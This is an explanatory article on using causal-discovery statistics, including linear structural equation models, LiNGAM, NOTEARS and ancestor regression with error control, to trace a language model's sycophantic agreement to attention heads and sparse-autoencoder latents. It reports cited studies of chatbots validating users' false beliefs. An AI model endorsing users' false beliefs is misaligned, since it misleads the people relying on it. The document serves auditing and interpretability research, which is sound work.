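# Causal discovery with false-discovery control for tracing a model's misbehaviour to its internal components

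## The task and the terms it needs

Causal discovery is the use of statistical methods to infer from data which variables influence which others, often from records of a system that nobody has disturbed. To apply it to a language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, researchers record the activity of the model's internal components over many inputs, fit a causal model to the records, and name the components that drive an unwanted behaviour. False-discovery control adds a stated limit on how many of those components may be named in error. The methods for each step exist, but no published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to a model's misbehaviour.

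Suppose a chatbot sometimes endorses its users' false beliefs, and an auditor wants to know which of its internal components are responsible. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a similar case at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, where a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They sampled 148 pairs of completions (a completion is the text a model writes in answer to a prompt). Each pair contained one appropriate and one inappropriate answer to the same prompt. Because the behaviour varies within each pair, an auditor can use statistics to look for what else varied with it.

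### Components

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A component is any measurable internal part of the model. Some components are part of the architecture, such as attention heads, which move information between token positions, and neurons, which are single units within a layer. A head outputs a list of numbers, so the auditor has to reduce the list to one number, such as its size along a chosen direction.

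Other components come from a second network that researchers train separately, the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations h at one layer, a vector of D numbers, turns them into a much longer vector z of K numbers, and rebuilds h from z. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

z = f(Wh + b),  ĥ = g(Vz + c)

Training sets the matrices W and V and the vectors b and c so that ĥ comes close to h while most entries of z stay at or near zero. Each entry of z is a sparse-autoencoder latent, one of many learned directions into which the autoencoder decomposes a model's activations. Auditors like latents because people can often name them. For example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing called their most powerful latent "provocative", after the inflammatory political prose that activated it.

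Cause and effect have a definite meaning inside such a system. An intervention, such as zeroing a neuron, sets a variable from outside and lets everything downstream recompute. Observational data are records of the system running without intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network together with a distribution of inputs as a causal model whose graph is the network's wiring. That graph is known exactly, but it is of little use to the auditor because almost everything in one layer feeds almost everything in the next. The auditor wants a smaller causal model showing which few components matter for this behaviour.

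### The linear causal model

The smaller model is a linear structural equation model (linear SEM), in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise term. Stack all the variables, the components and the behaviour score together, into a vector X, and their noise terms into a vector N. Then

X = AX + N

where the entry of the matrix A in row i and column j is the weight on the arrow from variable j to variable i, and zero if there is no arrow. The arrows form a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, when no chain of them leads back to its starting point. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, gives the standard vocabulary. Variable j is a parent of i if an arrow runs from j to i, and an ancestor of i if a chain of arrows does. The direct effect of j on i is the weight on the single arrow. The total effect is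 the sum, over all directed paths from j to i, of the products of the weights along each path.

A mechanism that Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes a convenient small example. When a user states a wrong answer to a factual question, a few attention heads in the earlier layers carry that opinion to the end of the prompt, where its influence shows from about layer 12. Heads from layer 17 onwards then fetch the answer that the opinion points to. Let X₁ be the activity of an early component, X₂ that of a late one, and X₃ the behaviour score, a number that says how strongly an output shows the misbehaviour under study. With invented weights, the equations might be:

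- X₁ = N₁
- X₂ = 0.8 X₁ + N₂
- X₃ = 0.3 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ + N₃

Solving X = AX + N for X gives X = (I − A)⁻¹N, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − A)⁻¹ holds the total effects:

| Total effect on | of X₁ (early) | of X₂ (late) | of X₃ (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (early) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ (late) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃ (score) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |

The early component's total effect on the score is 0.7, which is 0.3 along the direct arrow plus 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through the late component. The inverse gives this total because it equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, a sum that *Estimating Causal Effects in Gaussian Linear SCMs with Finite Data* (2026) uses to define total influence. Each power of A adds up the products of the arrow weights along paths with that number of arrows, and the series stops if the graph has no loops. Here A² has a single nonzero entry, the 0.4, and A³ is zero.

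*Identifying Total Causal Effects in Linear Models under Partial Homoscedasticity* (Strieder and Drton, 2024) defines the total effect of one variable on another as the change in the second variable's expected value for each unit by which an intervention shifts the first. Raising the early component by one unit raises the score by 0.7 on average, but by only 0.3 if the late component is held fixed.

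The auditor is after ancestors of the score, and parents alone would be too narrow a target. Delete the direct arrow and the early component stops being a parent, yet it still moves the score by 0.4. It may also be the better place to act. Chen and colleagues removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama by disabling a small set of early heads, and accuracy on questions without a stated opinion barely fell. (In the two other models they examined, the opinion signal lay across a broader set of heads.)

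*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that nothing inside a network is random once the input is fixed, so the variation that the noise terms represent has to come from the inputs. N₂ stands for whatever changes the late component from one record to the next without passing through its parents in the causal model.

Estimating effects from undisturbed records also requires assumptions, and there is reason to doubt two of them in neural networks. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two or more measured ones. Suppose the auditor never recorded the early component, X₁, and every noise term has a variance of 1. A regression of the score on the late component then gives a slope of 1.06/1.64, or about 0.65, although the true effect is 0.5. The slope is too large because the early component affects both the late component and the score, so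 the estimate for the late component includes some of the early component's influence.

Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection rather than effects that cancel out. If the direct weight in the example were −0.4 instead of 0.3, the two routes would cancel exactly, and the early component would be statistically independent of the score despite acting on it along two paths. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* notes that observed data provide no direct test for such a cancellation.

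### Choosing the rows

The records form a table with n rows, a column for each component, and a column for the score. The test for ancestors in *Ancestor regression in linear structural equation models* (Schultheiss and Bühlmann, 2022) is the closest fit to the auditor's question. Its guarantees assume that the rows are independent draws from one causal model. How well the records meet this assumption depends on what each row represents.

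The auditor reads each component at the last token before the answer when the data has one row per prompt. Chen and colleagues' prompts work well for this because each ends in a half-finished reply whose next token names the chosen answer. They kept only questions that the model got right when asked plainly and wrong after the user stated an opinion. This selection suits their experiments, which swapped activations between runs. Someone fitting a regression would also want questions on which the opinion didn't change the answer, because there is little variation to explain if every row shows the misbehaviour.

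A row can instead be a completion, with several from the same prompt. Completions of the same prompt share every activation over the prompt, so the columns have to come from the completion's tokens. However, an activation recorded after the chatbot has written its endorsement may be an effect of that endorsement. Single-token rows take even less compute to collect and come by the million, but neighbouring tokens in a text resemble one another. Treating a thousand tokens from one conversation as a thousand independent draws will make a test's results look far more certain than they are.

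At the other extreme, a row may be a whole training run. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, trained a small Llama model 40 times, each time rewarding it with a different grading rubric, and measured how often each resulting model agreed with users when it should not have. Forty rows might support claims about a handful of training factors, but they are far too few for sorting through thousands of latents.

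### Making a behaviour score

The easiest score to obtain comes from the model's own output. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns each candidate a number called a logit. Chen and colleagues use the difference between the logits of the correct answer and the answer the user suggested. This score is continuous and needs no judge, but it requires a known correct answer, and the two answers must start with different tokens.

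Researchers usually use a second language model to judge free-text answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a judge that sorts each answer into one of seven types, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), and adds a yes-or-no flag for unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. The judge matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 answers and the experts' verdicts on 92.9% of another 99.

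A 6 on the 0–6 scale is a good response when the user is right, so an auditor who used the scale on a mixture of true and false claims would find the components behind agreement in general. The flag is closer to the target, but it is coarse, and flagged answers can be very rare. When the prompt contained no information about the user, the rate of flagged answers ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models. At the lowest rate, 3,298 test prompts would produce about six flagged answers, too few for a regression. For such a model, the 0–6 scale applied only to false claims looks like the better choice.

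*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses a finer scale. Judges estimate from the wording how probable the user's message and the model's answer each make a claim sound. The Pander Score is the slope of the answer's estimate on the message's estimate, with both in log-odds, times 100. A score of 20 means that the answers move about a fifth as far as the user's stance does. In conversation, current flagship models ranged from essentially zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2).

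The Pander Score is a slope over many prompts, so it describes a whole model and fits tables whose rows are training runs. For rows that are prompts or completions, the auditor can use one of the score's inputs, the log-odds that the judges read from each answer, and add the user's stance as another column. The log-odds are continuous, so they suit a linear model better than a yes-or-no flag does.

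The judges' probabilities for answers correlated at 0.77 with the consensus of human raters. Random errors in the judges' scoring only add to the score's noise term, but systematic errors are more harmful. If a judge mistook warmth for agreement, for example, the analysis would list the components that produce warmth among the causes of the misbehaviour.

### Why use undisturbed records at all

Observational methods developed in fields where experiments are often too expensive, too slow or impossible (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). With a neural network, anyone who has the weights can run experiments by setting any component to any value. The reason to observe the network without intervening is that it takes less compute.

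One forward pass, a single run of the network over a text, is enough to record every component, but an exact test of one component on one text takes a separate pass. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use a sparse autoencoder with two million latents. Removing each latent for each of their 148 undesirable completions would take 296 million passes, while recording takes 148. According to *AtP* (2024), a full sweep over the components of the largest models takes millions to billions of passes. Retraining takes far more computation per test. Each of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 40 runs took 1,000 rounds of generating answers, grading them and updating the model.

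Attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how removing a component would change the output, also covers every component in a few passes, so the saving alone does not justify the statistical procedure. Attribution works on the network itself, whereas a linear SEM is only a fitted approximation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to rank latents and took the top 100, but a ranking does not show how many of its entries are there by chance. The statistical procedure is meant to fill that gap. It fits naturally as a filter, followed by exact tests on the components that pass.

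If an auditor tests two million latents at the 5% level and none of them affects the score, about 100,000 will look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration on a language model with random weights. Although the model had learned nothing, some of its internal activity correlated, at the uncorrected 5% level, with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

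Statisticians commonly limit such errors by controlling one of two rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false claims among the claims made. With the FDR held at 10%, a list of 50 latents will typically contain up to about five wrong ones. Holding the family-wise error rate at 5% keeps at least 19 audits in 20 free of wrong components, but usually means missing more of the right ones.

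After choosing the rows, score and error limit, the auditor checks whether records made without intervening on the model are enough to determine which way the arrows point. The auditor then tests whether each component is an ancestor of the score and corrects the results for the number of tests. If the routes between components also matter, the auditor learns the whole graph. To explain a single bad answer, the auditor looks for the component where that answer first departed from the usual pattern. The auditor then checks the findings by intervening on the shortlisted components, and can repeat the analysis with training factors in place of components to investigate where the behaviour came from.

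## When observational data can settle the direction of cause

Observational data can show the direction of cause only if the auditor knows something about the noise terms or the order of the variables. The auditor knows the order of a language model's components because the layers run in sequence, which removes most of the difficulty. Direction is still hard to determine for variables that have no fixed place in the network.

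### Why both directions can fit

The difficulty starts with the covariances that a linear SEM implies. Since X = (I − A)⁻¹N, every variable is a weighted sum of noise terms. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, write the resulting covariance matrix as

Σ_X = (I − A)⁻¹ Σ_N (I − A)⁻ᵀ

where Σ_N holds the variances and covariances of the noise terms and the superscript −ᵀ means the transpose of the inverse. Under causal sufficiency the noise terms are independent, so Σ_N has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. In the earlier three-variable example, with every noise variance equal to 1, the formula multiplies the table of total effects by its own transpose:

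| Covariance | X₁ (early) | X₂ (late) | X₃ (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (early) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| X₂ (late) | 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| X₃ (score) | 0.7 | 1.06 | 1.74 |

For instance, the covariance between the late component and the score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.06. The first product comes from the early component's noise, which reaches both, and the second comes from the late component's noise.

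If the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, this matrix determines the entire distribution. More records only make the estimates of its entries more precise, so the auditor cannot distinguish two models that imply the same matrix, however many records are collected.

Two variables can have the same variances and covariance whichever one is the cause. Let X have a variance of 1 and let Y = 0.8X + N, where N has a variance of 0.36. Then Y has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance is 0.8. Now suppose instead that Y causes X. Let Y have a variance of 1 and let X = 0.8Y + M, where M has a variance of 0.36. Both variances are again 1, and the covariance is again 0.8. But intervening to raise X by one unit raises Y by 0.8 in the first model and has no effect on Y in the second.

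The same thing happens with three variables. In one model, the score comes first and drives the late component with a weight of 0.61, then the score and the late component drive the early component with weights of 0.17 and 0.38. With suitable noise variances, this model reproduces the table above. An auditor who trusted it would conclude that the misbehaviour causes the components' activity.

### What colliders reveal

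Even in Gaussian data, some graphs can be distinguished by the independences they imply. In the chain X → Y → Z, X and Z are correlated, but they are independent among records with the same value of Y. The reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z have the same property, so no test of independence can tell the three apart. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent.

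A collider, X → Y ← Z, produces a different pattern of correlations. Suppose X and Z are independent with variances of 1, and Y = X + Z + N with a noise variance of 1. X and Z are uncorrelated across all the records, but their correlation is −0.5 among records with the same value of Y, because if Y is high although X is low, Z is probably high. No chain or fork produces this pattern, so both arrows must point into Y. Identifying a collider can also help determine the direction of other arrows. If a fourth variable W is connected only to Y, and W correlates with X, then the arrow must run from Y to W, because an arrow from W to Y would make W and X independent.

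In general, two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022, *From Statistical to Causal Learning*). Methods based on independence tests, such as the PC algorithm, use these colliders to orient as many arrows as they can and leave the rest undirected. They also have to assume faithfulness.

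The three-variable example contains no such collider, because an arrow connects the two components that affect the score. All six possible orders of the variables fit equally well. One would expect similarly dense connections among the components of a neural network, so colliders alone probably won't settle many causal directions for the auditor.

### Non-Gaussian noise

One way to determine the direction of cause from observational data relies on noise that is not Gaussian. In *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) proved that such noise makes the whole linear model identifiable, including the direction of each cause, if there are no hidden common causes. Their method is known as LiNGAM.

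An example shows why it helps. If X and N are drawn from uniform distributions, with the weight still 0.8 and the noise variance still 0.36, then X lies within ±1.73 and N within ±1.04. Regressing X on Y still gives a slope of 0.8, and the residual X − 0.8Y is still uncorrelated with Y, but it is no longer independent of Y. At the largest possible value of Y, about 2.42, both X and N must be at their maximum, so the residual can only be −0.21. When Y is zero, the residual can lie anywhere between −1.30 and 1.30. The reversed model requires noise that is independent of Y, so it fails. With Gaussian variables, the residual is independent of the predictor in both directions, so this test can't tell them apart.

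LiNGAM detects this dependence with independent component analysis (ICA). Given many records of several weighted sums of independent non-Gaussian sources, ICA recovers the weights. The "components" are these sources, which here are the noise terms, not parts of the language model. Since N = (I − A)X, ICA can estimate the matrix I − A, but it returns the rows in an arbitrary order and each at an arbitrary scale.

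In the two-variable example, the true rows are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1). ICA might return (−1.6, 2) followed by (3, 0). That order would put a zero on the diagonal, which I − A can't have, so (3, 0) must be the first row. In an acyclic model, only one row order avoids zeros on the diagonal. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives back (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1), and subtracting this matrix from I leaves a single weight, 0.8, on the arrow from X to Y. With finite data no entry is exactly zero, so the algorithm chooses the row order that best avoids small diagonal entries. It then looks for the variable order in which the weights come closest to all running from earlier variables to later ones.

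LiNGAM does not need faithfulness, but it needs many more records than variables. Its ICA step can also get stuck, so that different starting points give different answers. As Schultheiss and Bühlmann point out, two Gaussian noise terms are enough to make false causal claims unavoidable even with unlimited data, and noise that is only slightly non-Gaussian requires very large samples. Sparse-autoencoder latents look promising here because a variable that is zero on most inputs is far from Gaussian. But two million latents would require many millions of records, so LiNGAM could realistically handle only a shortlist.

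Nonlinearity can help for a related reason. If Y is a nonlinear function of X plus noise independent of X, then X usually cannot be written as a function of Y plus noise independent of Y. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe the linear Gaussian case as a notable exception.

### Equal noise variances

Observational data can settle the direction of cause even with Gaussian noise if every noise term has the same variance. Suppose X has a variance of 1 and Y = X + N, where N also has a variance of 1. Y then has a variance of 2, and the covariance of X and Y is 1. The reversed model is X = 0.5Y + M, where M has a variance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Its noise variances are 2 (for Y, which now has no causes) and 0.5. Only the forward model has equal noise variances, so an auditor who knows that the true noise variances are equal can infer the direction.

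Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved that this works for any number of variables. They suppose that two different graphs give the same distribution, then find a pair of variables whose arrow points in opposite directions in the two graphs, while their other parents are the same. Once those parents are fixed, equal noise forces one of the pair to have different variances in the two graphs, which contradicts the assumption. The result also holds if only the ratios between the noise variances are known. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) relaxes the condition further to cover some models with unequal noise.

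Peters and Bühlmann also simulated a model in which the effects along two causal paths cancel exactly. Their search for the best-fitting equal-variance graph found the right answer in all 100 simulated datasets, while two standard methods that rely on faithfulness got it wrong every time. In other simulations with ten variables, moderate differences between the noise variances reduced accuracy only slightly.

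Nothing suggests that the components of a language model have equal noise variances, and the condition barely makes sense for them. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) warns that rescaling the variables changes the noise terms, so the theorem cannot sensibly be applied in many applications. For example, doubling a latent's activations and halving the matching column of the autoencoder's output matrix V leaves the reconstruction unchanged but multiplies the latent's noise variance by four. A causal direction inferred from equal noise variances would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

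### The order of the layers

The auditor of a language model has better information than either of these assumptions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the computation in the Llama and Qwen models they studied. Each token has a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds. In layer l, the attention heads read the stream h and add their output a, and then the block that contains the neurons reads the updated stream and adds its output m:

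ĥ_l = h_l + a_l,  h_{l+1} = ĥ_l + m_l

Within one forward pass, a head in layer 17 cannot affect a head in layer 12. Two heads in the same layer can't affect each other, because both read the residual stream before either has written to it. The behaviour score comes after all the heads, so it can't affect any of them.

Once the order is known, ordinary regression finds the weights. Number the variables so that causes come before effects. Each variable is then a weighted sum of its predecessors plus a noise term, and if no common cause is missing, that noise term is independent of all the predecessors. This is the condition under which least squares converges on the true weights, whether or not the noise is Gaussian. In the three-variable example, regressing the score on both components means solving

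- 1 × b₁ + 0.8 × b₂ = 0.7
- 0.8 × b₁ + 1.64 × b₂ = 1.06

The solution is b₁ = 0.3 and b₂ = 0.5, the weights that generated the data. The regression doesn't assume faithfulness, so it still recovers the true weights, −0.4 and 0.5, when the direct weight is −0.4 and the two routes cancel.

To estimate a component's total effect, the auditor regresses the score on that component and everything before it, leaving out whatever comes after. The early component has nothing before it, so its coefficient is 0.7 / 1 = 0.7, which is the correct total effect. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) note in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that knowing the causal order is enough to estimate the effects of interventions consistently. When there are many predecessors, a regression that pushes small weights to zero can also remove false arrows from the causal graph.

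This argument depends heavily on recording every common cause. Layer order rules out arrows from later layers to earlier ones, but a forward correlation may still come from an unrecorded common cause. Leaving the early component out of the records inflated the late one's weight for this reason, even though the order was known. An auditor who records 100 latents out of two million risks the same error on a much larger scale.

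The order also holds only within a single forward pass. Each token the model generates enters the first layer of the next pass, so late-layer activity at one token can influence early-layer activity at the next. If each column holds a component's average over a whole completion, latents in layers 5 and 20 can affect each other, and there may be no acyclic order. Reading every component at the last token before the answer avoids this problem.

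The direction of cause is uncertain for variables that don't have a place in the sequence. For example, when a judge scores the same answer for warmth and agreement, the model might have agreed because it was being warm, or sounded warm because it agreed. The same problem affects concepts that an auditor reads off several layers at once, and some variables in a table of training runs. The grading rubric comes before the trained model's behaviour, but if the resulting models also differ in how often they flatter and how often they overstate their confidence, the timing doesn't show which tendency led to the other. To find the direction in all these cases, the auditor needs non-Gaussian noise, a helpful collider or an experiment.

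### Learning a graph by minimising a score

Many graph-learning methods ignore any known order and search for the DAG with the best score, typically its fit to the data minus a penalty for the number of arrows. (This score is unrelated to the behaviour score.) The search is hard because there are so many possible DAGs: 29,281 on five variables, about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, and about 2 × 10⁷² on twenty.

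Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search through graphs with a smooth optimisation over a matrix of weights. Their method, NOTEARS, minimises

(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁  subject to  tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here X is the table of n records, d is the number of variables, and W is the transpose of A. The first term is the squared error when each variable is predicted from its parents. The second term is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which discourages unnecessary arrows.

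The constraint excludes loops. W∘W is the matrix of squared weights, and the diagonal of its k-th power adds up the products of squared weights around every closed route of k arrows. The matrix exponential sums all these powers, dividing the k-th by k!, so its trace (the sum of its diagonal) exceeds d if and only if the graph contains a loop. If two variables affect each other with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the constraint function is about 0.16, and deleting either arrow brings it to zero. Because the function is smooth, a standard optimiser can follow its slope towards an acyclic graph, although it may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

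Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, use a different function for the same purpose:

−log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

For the same loop, with s = 1, the function equals 0.17. It works only if s exceeds the absolute value of every eigenvalue of W∘W; otherwise, some graphs with loops would also give zero. DAGMA starts where this condition holds and solves a series of unconstrained problems that end at a DAG. The new function penalises long loops more strongly, because it divides the k-th power by k rather than k!, and it runs about ten times faster. DAGMA also produced a published causal graph of features inside GPT-2.

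Both constraints forbid loops, but neither X → Y nor Y → X contains a loop, so the constraints can't determine the direction. The choice between the two depends on the squared error, which changes with the units of measurement.

### Reading the order off the variances

For two variables, the squared error of the model X → Y is the variance of X plus the variance left in Y after regressing it on X. When Y = X + N and X and N both have a variance of 1, the forward model has an error of 1 + 1 = 2 and the reversed model has an error of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the method chooses the forward model. If we record X in units ten times smaller, its variance rises to 100. The forward error becomes 100 + 1 = 101 and the reversed error 2 + 50 = 52, so the method reverses the arrow. Reisach and colleagues show that for two variables the squared error is always lower for the arrow from the lower-variance variable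 to the higher-variance one. In the first example, where X and Y both have a variance of 1, the errors tie at 1.36.

The rule tends to succeed in simulations because variables later in the causal order accumulate noise from everything above them. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in standard linear simulations. They also built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. This method matched NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM, on the raw simulated data. After they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS did far worse and no longer recovered the graph. Varsortability was 0.57 on a real dataset of protein measurements, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

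DAGMA came out after this study, but with a squared-error score it should be just as sensitive to units. Its good results on simulated linear data are therefore weak evidence that it can find causal directions inside a language model.

If activations grow with depth, their variance will tend to increase from layer to layer, and a graph learned from raw activations will have arrows that mostly run from earlier layers to later ones. The method could produce this apparently correct result just by sorting the variables by variance.

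The residual stream does usually grow. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured its norm (the length of the vector) in GPT-2 XL and found growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those layers, the norm grows almost fivefold and its square, which is the scale of variance, about 24-fold. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analysed. Csordás and colleagues also saw rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream grows because each layer adds its output to it, which lengthens the vector whenever the output is at right angles to it or points partly the same way.

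However, the trend is not uniform. Heimersheim and Turner found that the norm falls in parts of some models from the research group EleutherAI, and that the first token follows a different pattern. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), the first and last layers account for most of the change. *Peri-LN* (2025) traces differences in growth to where designers place the normalisation steps, which rescale the activations.

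Even when the residual stream grows with depth, the variance of the auditor's columns may not. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of the attention and neuron blocks grew more slowly than the stream, so columns that record individual heads may show a weaker trend. For latents, the trend depends on how the autoencoder's makers scaled the activations at each layer. The auditor can check by taking pairs of columns from different layers and finding the share in which the later layer's column has the larger variance. If that share is close to one, arrows that agree with the layer order are not evidence that the method has found causes.

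The behaviour score could easily break the pattern. A yes-or-no flag raised on 5% of answers has a variance of about 0.05. If the components have variances of 1 or more, minimising squared error would favour arrows from the flag to the components, making the misbehaviour a cause of the activity that produced it. Rescaling every column to a variance of 1 removes this bias but adds no information about direction. It is safer to forbid every arrow that runs against the layer order or out of the score. No loops are then possible, so the acyclicity constraint is unnecessary and the problem reduces to regressing each variable on its predecessors.

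## Testing which components lie upstream of the misbehaviour

Ancestor regression uses a single least-squares fit to test which variables are ancestors of a chosen one. Schultheiss and Bühlmann, who devised it, prove that in large samples it keeps false claims within a chosen limit, even when Gaussian noise hides the causal direction. The trade-off is that it misses some true ancestors. The auditor needs it mainly for variables with no fixed place in the network, because ordinary regression finds more true ancestors where the layer order already gives the direction.

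### The regression

Let Y be the variable whose ancestors the auditor wants, usually the behaviour score. Choose a nonlinear function f, such as the cube, and regress f(Y) on every variable in the table, including Y itself. Write X for the vector of all the variables, each with mean zero, and E[·] for an average over the distribution. With unlimited data, the coefficients are

β = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[X f(Y)]

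The central theorem is that if the data come from a linear SEM with independent noise terms and no loops, every variable that is neither Y nor an ancestor of Y has a coefficient of exactly zero. The noise can have any distribution and the edges any weights, as long as the expectations in the formula exist. The theorem doesn't assume faithfulness.

Y has to be among the predictors because the variables it affects would otherwise help to predict f(Y) and get nonzero coefficients. The function f has to be nonlinear because regressing Y on itself and all the other variables gives Y a coefficient of 1 and the others 0.

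The proof starts from X = (I − A)⁻¹N. Substituting this into the formula gives, for any variable k,

β_k = c_k − Σ_l A_lk c_l,  where c_l = E[N_l f(Y)] / Var(N_l)

The sum runs over the children of k, the variables that k has an arrow to. If variable l is neither Y nor an ancestor of Y, its noise never reaches Y, so N_l is independent of f(Y) and c_l is zero. If k is not an ancestor of Y, none of its children can be Y or an ancestor of Y, because k would then be an ancestor too. Every term in the formula is therefore zero.

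### A two-variable example

Let Y = X + N, where X and N are independent with variances of 1, and let f be the cube. Suppose X is uniform, so that E[X⁴] = 1.8, and N is Gaussian, so that E[N⁴] = 3. Expanding the cube gives

- E[XY³] = E[X⁴] + 3E[X²]E[N²] = 1.8 + 3 = 4.8
- E[NY³] = E[N⁴] + 3E[X²]E[N²] = 3 + 3 = 6

The arrow from X to Y has a weight of 1, so the coefficient of X is 4.8 − 1 × 6 = −1.2, which correctly indicates that X is an ancestor of Y. In the reverse test, the auditor regresses X³ on X and Y to see whether Y is an ancestor of X. Y has no children and its noise N is independent of X, so the coefficient of Y is E[NX³] = 0, and the test correctly finds no evidence that Y is an ancestor of X.

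The two 3s cancel whatever the distributions are, so the coefficient of X is just E[X⁴] − E[N⁴]:

| X | N | Coefficient of X (is X an ancestor of Y?) | Coefficient of Y (is Y an ancestor of X?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | Gaussian | −1.2 | 0 |
| Gaussian | uniform | 1.2 | 0 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| uniform | uniform | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient only helps to decide whether X is an ancestor of Y. It does not measure X's effect on Y, since it can be negative even when X raises Y.

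LiNGAM can orient the arrow in the last row, but no function of Y helps to predict what remains of X after a linear regression on Y. This is because X and N have the same distribution, which makes them interchangeable given their sum, so the average of X among records with a given Y is exactly Y/2. No function of Y helps in the Gaussian row either. If X and N have different distributions with the same fourth moment, the cube fails but another function may work.

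### From coefficients to p-values

With n records and d variables, least squares gives an estimate of each coefficient, which the auditor divides by its standard error:

z_k = β̂_k / √(σ̂² [(xᵀx)⁻¹]_kk)

Here x is the table of records and σ̂² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − d. For a non-ancestor, z_k approaches a standard normal distribution as n grows, so the p-value is 2(1 − Φ(|z_k|)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For this result to hold, the variables must have finite fourth moments and f(Y)² must have a finite mean, so when f is the cube, the score needs a finite sixth moment.

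For a detectable ancestor, |z| grows with the square root of n. In the first row of the table, |z| is centred on about 0.15√n, so it reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for a single test, at around 170 records.

Schultheiss and Bühlmann recommend odd functions, since an even one such as the square gives every variable a coefficient of zero when the noise is symmetric. They use the cube because it is the simplest odd choice and did about as well as the alternatives in simulations. However, a few extreme scores can dominate a cubed column. The normal approximation may also be poor for a latent that is active on only ten rows, so sparse latents will probably need large tables to give reliable p-values.

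### Ancestors that the test cannot find

Schultheiss and Bühlmann know of only two situations in which no choice of f reveals an ancestor. In the first, the ancestor and every child through which it reaches the target have Gaussian noise. In the second, the ancestor reaches the target through a single child, whose noise has the same distribution as the ancestor's noise multiplied by the weight on the arrow between them. The two-uniform case above is an example of the second.

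Exact matches should be rare, but near matches also weaken the test. When every noise variance is 1 and f is the cube, the formula for β_k simplifies to

β_k = t_k³κ_k − Σ_l A_lk t_l³κ_l

where t_k is the total effect of variable k on the score and κ_k is the excess kurtosis of its noise, E[N_k⁴] − 3. This is 0 for Gaussian noise, −1.2 for uniform noise and 3 for the heavy-tailed Laplace distribution. In the three-variable example from earlier, the total effects on the score are 0.7 for the early component, 0.5 for the late one and 1 for the score itself. The coefficients are therefore

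- early component: 0.343κ₁ − 0.1κ₂ − 0.3κ₃
- late component: 0.125κ₂ − 0.5κ₃

If both components have Laplace noise and the score has Gaussian noise, the components' coefficients are 0.73 and 0.375, so the test can find both. If the score's noise instead has an excess kurtosis of 0.75, the late component's coefficient falls to zero, even though the component still affects the score.

Cancelling effects are less of a problem. When the direct weight is −0.4 and the two routes cancel, the early component's coefficient is −0.1κ₂ + 0.4κ₃. This is −0.3 if both components have Laplace noise and the score has Gaussian noise, so the test can still identify the component as an ancestor.

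### Testing a whole network

To find the ancestors of every variable, the algorithm takes each one in turn as the target. This gives d(d − 1) p-values, or 10,100 for a shortlist of 100 components and a score. The algorithm then

1. corrects the p-values for the number of tests with Holm's method, which limits the family-wise error rate
2. records k as an ancestor of j wherever the corrected p-value is below the chosen level
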